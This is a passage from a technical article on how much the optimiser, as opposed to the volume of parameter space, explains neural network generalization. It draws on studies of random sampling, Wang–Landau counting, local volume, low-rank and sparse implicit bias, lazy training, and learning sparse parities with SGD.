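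In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to four tasks. They used molecular dynamics, treating the weights as the positions of particles and simulating the particles' motion. An uncorrected simulation would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions. The method therefore keeps a running estimate of the volume at each combination of training loss and test performance, and pushes the simulation away from combinations it has already found to be large. Once the simulation visits all the combinations about equally often, the researchers can use these corrections to calculate the relative volumes and find which test performance has the most volume at low training loss.

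These high-entropy networks generally matched or beat SGD-trained networks. On MNIST with 250 training images, they reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 68% for SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. If it holds, most of the parameter volume that fits the training data generalizes well, and SGD makes generalization slightly worse.

The advantage depended on width. In one example, it shrank as the networks got wider and had largely disappeared by a width of 1,000. The abstract of the version published in 2026 describes the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width and random sampling does not, even though the two experiments' results differ on which method is better.

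### Counting networks with binary weights

To test whether the size of the training set explained these conflicting results, Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate sizes, using networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$. A network with $N$ such weights has $2^N$ possible settings, so measuring volume becomes a matter of counting. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images correctly and have test accuracy $Q$. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which rules out checking every setting, so they estimated $g$ with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It starts with the same estimate for every combination and takes a random walk through the settings:

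1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Measure the new training and test accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current combination by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718.

The acceptance rule makes the walk less likely to enter combinations that it has estimated to be common. If one combination has a million times as many settings as another, flips lead to it far more often, but the rule accepts those moves less often by the same factor. With correct estimates, the walk would spend equal time in every combination. Whenever the visits become roughly even, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root so that later corrections are smaller. The algorithm is slow because each step tests the network on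 all the training and test images. The largest MNIST run took 645 hours, with several walks running in parallel on separate GPUs.

The number of networks that fit the training images perfectly peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so random sampling would almost always give a result near that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with small-batch gradient training and with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. The table gives the full-batch method's lead in test accuracy over random sampling, in percentage points, on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

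| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient descent's leads over random sampling were all smaller at 600 images than at 30, but most of the decline came before 300, and the leads at 600 were still about 5 to 14 points. For the deeper MNIST network, the lead rose again between 300 and 600 images, although results varied a lot between training runs. With small batches, the lead rose slightly over that interval in three of the six cases.

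Measuring the optimiser's advantage in percentage points also makes its decline look more general than it is, because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure more data reduced the optimiser's advantage only on Fashion-MNIST.

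Training set size can't fully explain why the earlier results disagree either. Yang and colleagues found random sampling about 8 points ahead on MNIST with 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found full-batch gradient descent 8 to 17 points ahead with 300. The two experiments used different networks, and only one restricted the weights to two values. The quality of the gradient training may also matter, as it did in the dispute over LeNet. SGD reached only 68% in the first experiment, whereas the gradient-trained networks in the second averaged between 77% and 84%.

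Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is the basic explanation. The volume of solutions that generalize depends on the test data, not just on the network and its training set. They think simplicity bias is more fundamental. An architecture is biased toward some functions, and a large share of the volume that fits the training data generalizes well only if the task suits that bias.

### What a lead in accuracy implies

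A lead over random sampling shows that optimiser ratios are not all equal to 1. Let $a(f)$ be the test accuracy of function $f$ and $r(f)$ its optimiser ratio. Counting only training runs that fit $S$, the average accuracy of trained networks is

$$\bar a_{OPT}=\sum_f P_B(f\mid S)\,r(f)\,a(f).$$

If every ratio $r(f)$ were 1, the average accuracy of trained networks, $\bar a_{OPT}$, would equal the average for random sampling, $\bar a_B$. When trained networks are more accurate on average, the largest ratio must be at least $\bar a_{OPT}/\bar a_B$. By the same argument applied to errors, the smallest ratio is at most $(1-\bar a_{OPT})/(1-\bar a_B)$.

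These limits are weak. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, where the averages were 96.3% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling, they imply only that SGD found some function at least 1.16 times as often as random sampling did, and another at most 0.22 times as often. Mingard and colleagues described ratios between roughly 0.1 and 10 as close agreement. A 13.5-point gap could arise even if every ratio fell within that range, so the two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

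The same lead in average accuracy could come from gradient descent finding the better networks slightly more often than random sampling does, or enormously more often. For the base MNIST network at 600 images, random sampling averages 75% and gradient descent 88.5%. If half the fitting volume had an accuracy of 60% and the other half 90%, gradient descent would only need to find the better half in 95% of runs, which is 1.9 times as often as random sampling. But if nearly all fitting networks scored 75% and only one in $10^{50}$ scored 88.5%, gradient descent would have to find that tiny group about $10^{50}$ times as often.

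The binary networks look more like the second case, because the number of fitting networks falls rapidly on either side of the peak. The peaks also became sharper as the training set grew, so a shrinking lead in accuracy doesn't imply a shrinking ratio. The ratio for this example can't be calculated from the published curves, because each covers a range of about 10 points around its peak, and gradient descent's average is 13.5 points above the peak.

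Equal accuracy does not show that the optimiser is neutral, because two methods can find the same function and still produce networks that compute it in systematically different ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a widely used optimiser. Both groups had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and both generalised perfectly. After further training to memorise noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks kept only about 75%. The sampled networks' weights had a richer internal structure, which may have protected them.

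### Volume around a trained network

Counting is impractical for large networks, but researchers can start from one trained network and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves similarly. Scherlis and Belrose call this the network's local volume. They measure the difference in behaviour by the KL divergence, which compares two networks' output probabilities and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The similar region contains every weight setting reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without the average divergence exceeding a tolerance. The local volume is the region's probability under the initialization distribution.

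To estimate the region's volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions and find the distance $r$ to the edge in each one. The volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. In an image network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the edge is only 1% farther away than in another contributes about $10^{14,700}$ times as much. A few directions in which the edge is unusually far away therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. The simple method is right on average over an impossibly large number of samples, but a typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small.

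Scherlis and Belrose improve their estimate by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The Adam optimiser records information that helps identify these directions. Scherlis and Belrose treat higher estimates as better because large overestimates are very unlikely, but they don't know how far even their best estimates are from the truth.

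The estimate for Pythia 31M, one in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$, uses a tolerance of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimated volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of weights. With about 31 million weights, a tenfold looser tolerance would make the probability about $10^{15,000,000}$ times as large. A related measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how volume grows near zero tolerance. The estimate leaves out other regions of weight space where networks behave the same way, so it is best read as a rough lower limit on the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M.

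Comparisons between networks are more informative because some of the errors should affect both estimates similarly. Scherlis and Belrose adapted a method from Huang and colleagues for producing "poisoned" networks, which fit the training data but generalize badly. The method adds a term to the usual loss to reward wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than a normally trained one. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically.

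This fits the volume hypothesis, because the network that needed extra pressure to generalize badly occupied a smaller region. But a small volume does not by itself indicate poor generalization. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, while it was learning more slowly, and Pythia's volume shrank steadily as it improved. A network that has learned more must satisfy more constraints, whether from useful knowledge or memorized mistakes. Local volume is therefore most useful for comparing networks that fit the training data equally well.

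Scherlis and Belrose favour a modest version of the volume hypothesis, in which the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but some points within the region may be more likely than others. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they measure the volume of the regions where training ends, not how many starting points lead there. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring volume around the starting weights instead, to estimate how much of the initialization distribution leads to a given behaviour after training. That would come close to measuring the optimiser probability.

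## How gradient descent magnifies small initial components

Differences in test accuracy can show that gradient descent favors some functions that fit the training data over others, but not why. An explanation is possible for networks simple enough that their training has an exact solution. Under gradient descent, though not under Guess and Check, a pattern in these networks' weights that starts close to zero can grow exponentially, and patterns that matter more for fitting the data grow faster. A modest difference in growth rates soon becomes a very large difference in size.

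### Exponential growth in a two-layer network

The simplest example is again the linear network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. If the data call for an overall multiplier of $s$, we can write the loss as $\frac12(s-ab)^2$. When the steps of gradient descent are very small, they approximate a continuous motion:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab).$$

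Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. If the two start out equal, or balanced, they stay equal, because $a^2-b^2$ never changes. The strength $u=ab$ then obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-ab)=2u(s-u).$$

While $u$ is tiny, this is close to $du/dt=2su$, which means exponential growth at a rate proportional to $s$. Growth slows as $u$ approaches $s$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, give the full solution for a starting strength $u_0$:

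$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0}.$$

To extend this to larger networks, they use singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into components. Each component connects one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and $s$ measures how strongly the two occur together in the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation above independently of the others.

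Suppose two components both start at a strength of 0.001, and their strengths in the data are 1 and 0.1.

| Time | Component with $s=1$ | Component with $s=0.1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.0015 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.0027 | 358 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.0069 | 144 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 17 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.0996 | 10 |

The first component is only 10 times as strong as the second in the data, but at time 5 it is 358 times as strong in the network. The ratio exceeds 10 because the network multiplies two trainable weights. In a one-layer network, the equation would be $du/dt=s-u$, and if both components started at zero, the ratio would be exactly 10 throughout training.

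By time 50 the ratio is back to 10, because the data determine both strengths and training eventually learns them. The magnification therefore changes the final function only if training stops early or if the network can fit the data without the weaker components.

If the stronger component starts at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, it takes only about twice as long to reach half its final strength (time 6.9 instead of 3.5). But the smaller start greatly widens the gap between the components. When the stronger one reaches half strength, it is about 126,000 times as strong as the other, compared with about 250 times for the larger start.

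In practice, starting weights don't line up neatly with the components, so Saxe and colleagues ran simulations from small random weights and found that the formula was a good approximation. A network with tanh units behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this likely depends on the problem.

### Why the solutions have low rank

The rank of a linear network's function is the number of components with nonzero strength. At time 5 the example network is nearly rank one, since one component is close to its full strength and the other has barely grown. If the first component were enough to fit the data, the error would vanish at about this point and the second would stop growing.

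Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved that if the starting weights are random with typical size $\epsilon$, the weights along all other components are only about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ by the time those along the strongest component reach an ordinary size. Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest strengths in the data. With strengths of 1 and 0.1, the exponent is 0.9, so reducing the size of the starting weights reduces the other weights almost in proportion. When the two strengths are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the components grow together.

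After learning one component, the network is close to a saddle point, where every slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The loss stays almost flat while the next component grows from nearly nothing, then drops when that component is large enough to affect it. Zhang and colleagues describe similar stages in other architectures. ReLU networks add kinks to their function, convolutional networks add filters, and attention models add attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text.

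Random initialization matters more in simplified attention layers than in the linear case, where differences in the data determine which component grows first. In the attention model, each unit's growth rate also depends on its own size, so units that start slightly larger grow faster and widen their lead. For example, if a unit's size $x$ grows at the rate $x^2$, a unit that starts at 0.02 grows without bound as time approaches 50, when one that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.02. The data still determine what the network needs to learn, but which head learns it first depends largely on the random initialization.

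The theory is less complete for deep nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in the best direction for escaping the region near zero, the largest component of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which guarantees only a factor of two at layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have proved stage-by-stage learning for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but that proving it for the whole of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

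### Width and depth in matrix factorization

Low-rank growth can affect the final function when many functions fit the data. A common test case is recovering a hidden target matrix from training examples that each give one weighted sum of its entries. When there are fewer sums than entries, infinitely many matrices fit. If the target has low rank, a method biased toward low-rank matrices may still recover it. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied networks that represent the matrix as a product of layers in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*

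Their first theorem covers networks of fixed depth and increasing width $k$. Let $L_{train}$ be the error on the sums in the training data and $L_{gen}$ the error on the independent sums that the training data leave out. For any fixed tolerances,

$$P\big(L_{gen}<\epsilon_{gen}\mid L_{train}<\epsilon_{train}\big)-P\big(L_{gen}<\epsilon_{gen}\big)\to 0\quad\text{as } k\to\infty.$$

Guess and Check therefore does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, because the entries of the matrix are independent normal variables in the infinite-width limit. Fitting the known sums then gives no information about the unknown ones. For example, a 5-by-5 matrix with 15 known sums has ten unknown ones. If a random network has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough on each, its chance of being close on all ten is $10^{-10}$, whether or not it fits the data.

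Gradient descent does much better than random sampling in the case where there is a proof. Alexander and colleagues restate a theorem by Soltanolkotabi's group about two-layer linear networks that start from tiny random weights. If the training sums roughly preserve the overall size of any low-rank matrix, gradient descent recovers the low-rank target almost exactly, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with width. If random sampling succeeds once in $10^{10}$ fits and gradient descent nearly always succeeds, gradient descent finds good solutions about ten billion times as often.

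That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the two methods use different starting distributions. The gradient descent theorem requires weights whose variance shrinks roughly as $k^{-13.5}$, while the Guess and Check theorem keeps the variance at an ordinary scale. If Guess and Check drew Gaussian weights as small as gradient descent's, they would almost never fit the data. But the few draws that did fit would mostly be those with the smallest total squared weight, which in a two-layer linear network also favours low rank. So some of gradient descent's advantage probably comes from starting with tiny weights, which would change the posterior too.

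Depth has the opposite effect on Guess and Check. The second theorem considers a linear network with a rank-one target and a prior that rescales the product of the layers to a standard size. It shows that Guess and Check's chance of generalizing badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of layers. Multiplying many random matrices magnifies differences between components, much as training does over time. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers would produce a ratio of about 58. Most very deep random networks are therefore close to rank one before training starts, so the architecture already favours functions like the target and the optimiser has less to contribute.

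Alexander and colleagues used 5-by-5 targets of rank one with 15 training sums, and repeated each test eight times. For Guess and Check, they drew $10^8$ random networks per trial in the width tests and $10^9$ in the depth tests, then averaged the error over all the networks that fitted the data within a tolerance. This average error rose to chance level as two-layer networks got wider, and approached gradient descent's error as networks of width five got deeper, up to ten layers. Gradient descent generalized well throughout with linear and tanh units, but less well with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative signals instead of removing them. Ordinary ReLU networks fitted the data too rarely for Guess and Check to be practical.

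A preference for low rank can also be too strong. With rank-two targets and 22 training sums, the deeper networks trained by gradient descent generalized less well and tended to learn matrices of lower effective rank than the target.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorems. The results contain unspecified constants, so they don't cover networks below some unknown width or depth. The width theorem excludes ReLU units and keeps the training tolerance fixed as width grows. With a much stricter tolerance, Guess and Check might still succeed, and they could rule this out only under stronger assumptions. The two theorems also use different priors, since only the depth theorem rescales the weights.

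### An optimiser that grows all components equally

Changing only the optimiser is another way to isolate its influence. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. At each step, Muon splits the proposed change to a weight matrix into components and makes them all roughly the same size. In a simplified version, every component grows at the same speed, so the weak ones reach their full strength first. In the two-component example, the ratio would never exceed 10.

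To see whether this affects generalization, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared layer. The task was the same for every input-output pair, but they trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those pairs perfectly. The SGD-trained network also worked on the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires. The Muon-trained network had memorized the training pairs separately and did poorly on new ones. If both networks started from the same distribution of weights, they share a posterior, so at least one must have departed from it substantially.

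Learning strong components first is not always an advantage. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit's shape better than Muon did, but when the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it more and Muon did better.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Gradient descent can also favour a solution by continuing after the network fits the data. Consider a linear classifier, such as the perceptron. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, many others do too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent always approaches the same one, the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. With a suitably small learning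 rate and a standard loss, the weights at step $t$ are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, if at all.

The loss on a correctly classified example falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the boundary. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the nearest examples, and each step moves the boundary away from them. Training keeps adding to the weights, so the starting weights eventually become negligible by comparison. Randomly sampled weights have zero probability of pointing exactly in the maximum-margin direction, but gradient descent converges to that direction from any starting weights.

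Convergence is very slow because the remaining difference in direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Early stopping, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, leaves little time for this effect. It may contribute to the larger margins that Peleg and Hein found under SGD, although their networks were nonlinear and the theorem doesn't cover them. Other optimisers lead to different solutions. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin based on a different measure of distance.

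### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

The scale of the starting weights can determine which solution gradient descent reaches. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own weights. Input $i$ is multiplied by $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$, and every weight starts at $\alpha$. The model can compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression.

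When several sets of multipliers fit the data, very large starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of squares, $\sum_i\beta_i^2$. Very small starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, which tends to be sparse, meaning most multipliers are zero. Woodworth and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the cases in between.

For a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and the answer 2, the multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of every solution satisfy $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$. Their formula gives multipliers of about 0.80 and 0.39 when $\alpha=1$, but 0.9995 and 0.001 when $\alpha=0.001$. The first input is twice as large, so its multiplier grows at twice the exponential rate. From a tiny start, the first multiplier fits the example before the second has grown noticeably.

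This preference helps when the true rule is sparse, meaning that only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter. Training then requires a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$ with small starting weights, but to $d$ with large ones. For five relevant inputs out of 10,000, those quantities are about 46 and 10,000. With slightly more data than the minimum, much larger starting weights also work. A similar effect may help explain why gradient descent's lead over random sampling generally shrank with more training data in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

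In a two-layer diagonal network, the starting weights may have to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse solution, which makes training very slow at first. With three or more layers, they can be much larger. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that if one layer's weights start much larger than the other's, training can fail to find a sparse solution even when the overall scale is small.

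### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Large starting weights remove the magnification because they barely change during training. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both start at 100, and we subtract the initial output so that the network starts at zero. Raising $ab$ by 1 takes a change of only 0.005 in each weight, so they learn at an almost constant rate. Different components then grow in proportion to their strengths in the data, as they do in a one-layer network. If $a$ and $b$ start at 0.03 instead, each has to grow more than thirtyfold for the same increase in $ab$, and its effect on the other's learning grows by the same factor.

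Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call the first kind of training lazy. Throughout lazy training, the network behaves like its straight-line approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The slopes $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ act as fixed features of the input, and training only changes how the network combines them. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, these slopes change substantially as the network adapts to the data.

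Chizat and colleagues moved networks between the regimes by changing the scale of the initial weights. In one experiment, they trained a larger network on the outputs of a network with three hidden units. When the larger network started from small weights, its units turned toward the directions of those three units. When it started from large weights, its units barely moved and it generalized worse.

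On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 91.0% test accuracy with standard training but only 56.7% with lazy training. VGG-11 reached 89.7% with standard training and 61.7% with lazy training. The lazy networks also fit the training images poorly, with accuracies of 55.0% and 61.0%, so much of the gap comes from a failure to fit the data rather than from which of the functions that fit the data training selects.

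Very wide networks with standard initialization also become lazy, because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in output. Chizat and colleagues argue that the networks that perform well in practice are far from this lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues found that their deep ReLU networks were at its edge when initialized in standard ways, and they expect networks there to train easily and still generalize well.

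The starting distribution predicts more about the outcome of lazy training than about the outcome of training from very small weights. In the diagonal network, suppose the weights for the second input start three times as large as those for the first. In the lazy limit, the solution to the one-example problem changes from 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.31 and 1.38. In the small-weight limit, it stays at 1 and 0 because exponential growth eventually outweighs any fixed initial difference.

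Even in the lazy regime, where the initial features determine everything the network can learn, the distribution of trained functions need not match the Bayesian posterior, so a function's optimiser ratio can differ from 1. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that when a network is extremely wide and gradient descent trains only its last layer, each run produces an exact sample from the posterior. If gradient descent trains every layer, the distribution of trained functions still follows from the starting distribution, but it is generally not the posterior. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the difference to the features used. Training the last layer uses only the outputs of the random layers below it, while training every layer also uses the output's gradients with respect to all the earlier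 weights.

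## When the gradient points to a rare function, and when it does not

A component of a linear network grows because the training data contain a correlation between a pattern in the inputs and the output. For some functions, the data contain no simple correlation for gradient descent to magnify. The standard example is sparse parity. Each input consists of $n$ independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them:

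$$y=\prod_{i\in R}x_i.$$

The network has to find the hidden set $R$ of relevant inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to finding which $k$ of $n$ switches control a light bulb, when flipping any one of the $k$ always changes whether the bulb is on. Knowing how only $k-1$ of those switches are set gives no information about whether the bulb is on.

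With 51 inputs, four of them relevant, there are 249,900 candidate sets. The squares of a network's correlations with all 249,900 parities add up to at most 1, so its correlation with the right one is typically no more than about $1/\sqrt{249{,}900}=0.002$. That corresponds to an accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the probability that a random network solves the task as $2^{-\Omega(n)}$, which falls at least exponentially as $n$ grows.

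### A weak signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that several kinds of network learn sparse parities under ordinary training. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. Their analysis shows that the gradient favours the relevant inputs from the start, so SGD does not find them by random search.

A single ReLU neuron with no threshold and starting weights of 1 or $-1$ is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Increasing the weight on input $i$ changes the neuron's output in proportion to $x_i$ when the neuron is on and has no effect when it is off. So the part of that weight's gradient that depends on the labels is, up to sign and scale, the average of $y\,x_i$ over all examples, with examples where the neuron is off counted as zero.

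Multiplying the label by a relevant input $x_i$ cancels that input, because $x_i^2=1$. With $k=4$, this leaves a product of three inputs. Multiplying by an irrelevant input gives a product of five. Whether the neuron is on depends on all 51 inputs, so its state correlates slightly with every product of three or five inputs, and more strongly with products of three.

As $n$ grows, the gradient generally shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ on a relevant input and like $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ on an irrelevant one, ignoring constants. For this neuron, with odd $n$ and even $k$, an exact formula gives about 0.0011 for each relevant input and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one, a ratio of $(n-k)/(k-1)$, or about 16. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two gradients a Fourier gap, because products of inputs play the same role for functions of binary inputs as waves do for ordinary functions.

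For odd $k$ above 1, both gradients are exactly zero when the neuron has no threshold, because such a neuron is uncorrelated with products of an even number of inputs. A suitable threshold restores the gradient signal.

### How small steps add up

A gradient of 0.0011 is too small to detect in a single batch. Each example contributes 1, $-1$ or 0 to the estimate, so a batch of 32 has a random error of about 0.125, roughly 110 times the gradient. But the gradient pushes the weight in the same direction at every step, while the errors partly cancel. Over $T$ steps, the total push grows in proportion to $T$ and the total error only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. In this example, they become equal after about 12,000 steps, or 380,000 examples. After 190,000 steps, the push is four times the error.

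This estimate assumes fresh examples and a gradient of constant size. In real training, the gradient should grow as the relevant weights outgrow the others, since the neuron's state then depends more on the relevant inputs.

The loss barely moves during this period because knowing only some of a parity's relevant inputs doesn't help predict it. A network that has identified three of the four still has to guess. The weights change steadily in the right direction while loss and accuracy look unchanged, which Barak and colleagues call hidden progress. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training has stalled or that a rare function is out of reach.

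### When noise hides the signal

The signal shrinks quickly as the number of relevant inputs grows. The table applies the exact formula to 51 inputs. Its last column gives the number of fresh examples needed for the accumulated signal to equal the accumulated error.

| Relevant inputs | Candidate sets | Gradient on a relevant input | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 0.056 | 160 |
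| 4 | 249,900 | 0.0011 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 18,009,460 | 0.000073 | 93 million |
| 8 | 636,763,050 | 0.0000081 | 7.6 billion |

Forty examples would normally be enough to rule out all 636,763,049 wrong sets of eight, because a wrong set matches each new label only half the time. Gradient descent needs billions of examples because it uses them only through averages, in which the evidence is barely detectable.

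Theorists study this limitation with a model called statistical queries. A statistical-query method never sees individual examples. It asks for averages over the data, and each answer may be wrong by up to $\tau$. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because a gradient is an average and a finite batch estimates it imperfectly. Getting the error down to $\tau$ takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ examples. Edelman and colleagues give a version of the resulting limit for a network with $r$ weights that takes $T$ training steps. If

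$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom{n}{k},$$

then for at least one choice of the relevant inputs, the first $T$ steps are independent of that choice with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights. The proof uses the fact that any one gradient correlates noticeably with only a few of the candidate parities. For the rest, errors of size $\tau$ can hide the difference between the true gradient and the gradient the network would receive if every label were zero.

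Suppose 20 of 100 inputs are relevant, so there are about $5.4\times10^{20}$ possible sets of relevant inputs. Suppose also that a network with a million weights trains for a million steps, with gradient errors of up to 0.001. The theorem then implies that for some set of 20 inputs, at least 99% of starting points lead to a training path that carries no information about the answer.

This limit holds without any unproved assumption about which problems are hard for computers, but it assumes the worst possible errors, whereas sampling errors in real training are random. It also covers only methods that work through averages. A program that instead treats each example as an equation can solve for the relevant inputs with little more than $n$ examples, if the labels contain no mistakes.

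If the training set contains every possible input, the parity is the only function that fits, so its posterior probability is 1 however rare it was among random networks. If gradient training never finds it, its optimiser ratio is zero. Guess and Check would eventually find it, though possibly after an enormous number of draws.

### Staircases

Gradient descent can learn a product of many inputs much faster if the target also contains smaller products that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare a plain parity, $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, with what they call a staircase:

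$$z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the relevant inputs, and their positions are again unknown. The first term makes $z_1$ correlate strongly with the output, so the network learns it quickly. Once its neurons respond to $z_1$, only one unknown input remains in the second term, and the gradient on $z_2$ becomes large. The same then happens with $z_3$ and $z_4$. In the plain parity, the network must learn all four together.

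The staircase is far easier to learn than the parity, although counting the candidate functions would suggest the opposite. The order of the inputs matters in a staircase but not in a parity, so each set of four inputs gives 24 staircases and only one parity. With 51 inputs, there are 5,997,600 possible staircases and 249,900 possible parities.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with a quantity called the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the target's terms are added one at a time, in the order that makes this number smallest. They conjecture that SGD, using a fresh example at each step, needs about $n^{\max(L-1,1)}$ steps to learn a function with leap $L$. The table shows this estimate for $n = 100$ inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

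| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | $10^2$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $10^6$ |
| $z_1z_2\cdots z_8$ | 8 | $10^{14}$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4+z_1z_2\cdots z_8$ | 4 | $10^6$ |

Adding a single intermediate term thus cuts the number of steps needed to learn the product of eight inputs by a factor of about a hundred million. In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs learned a target whose terms were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, one for each term, separated by long plateaus. Under the conjecture, the product of 14 inputs would take about $10^{26}$ steps to learn by itself, but the largest leap in this target is only five.

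The proof covers a narrower case than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately, and it assumes that the leaps get larger as training proceeds. The conjecture excludes a small set of functions, some of which have a leap of 1 but take longer to learn than the rule predicts.

### Width and lucky neurons

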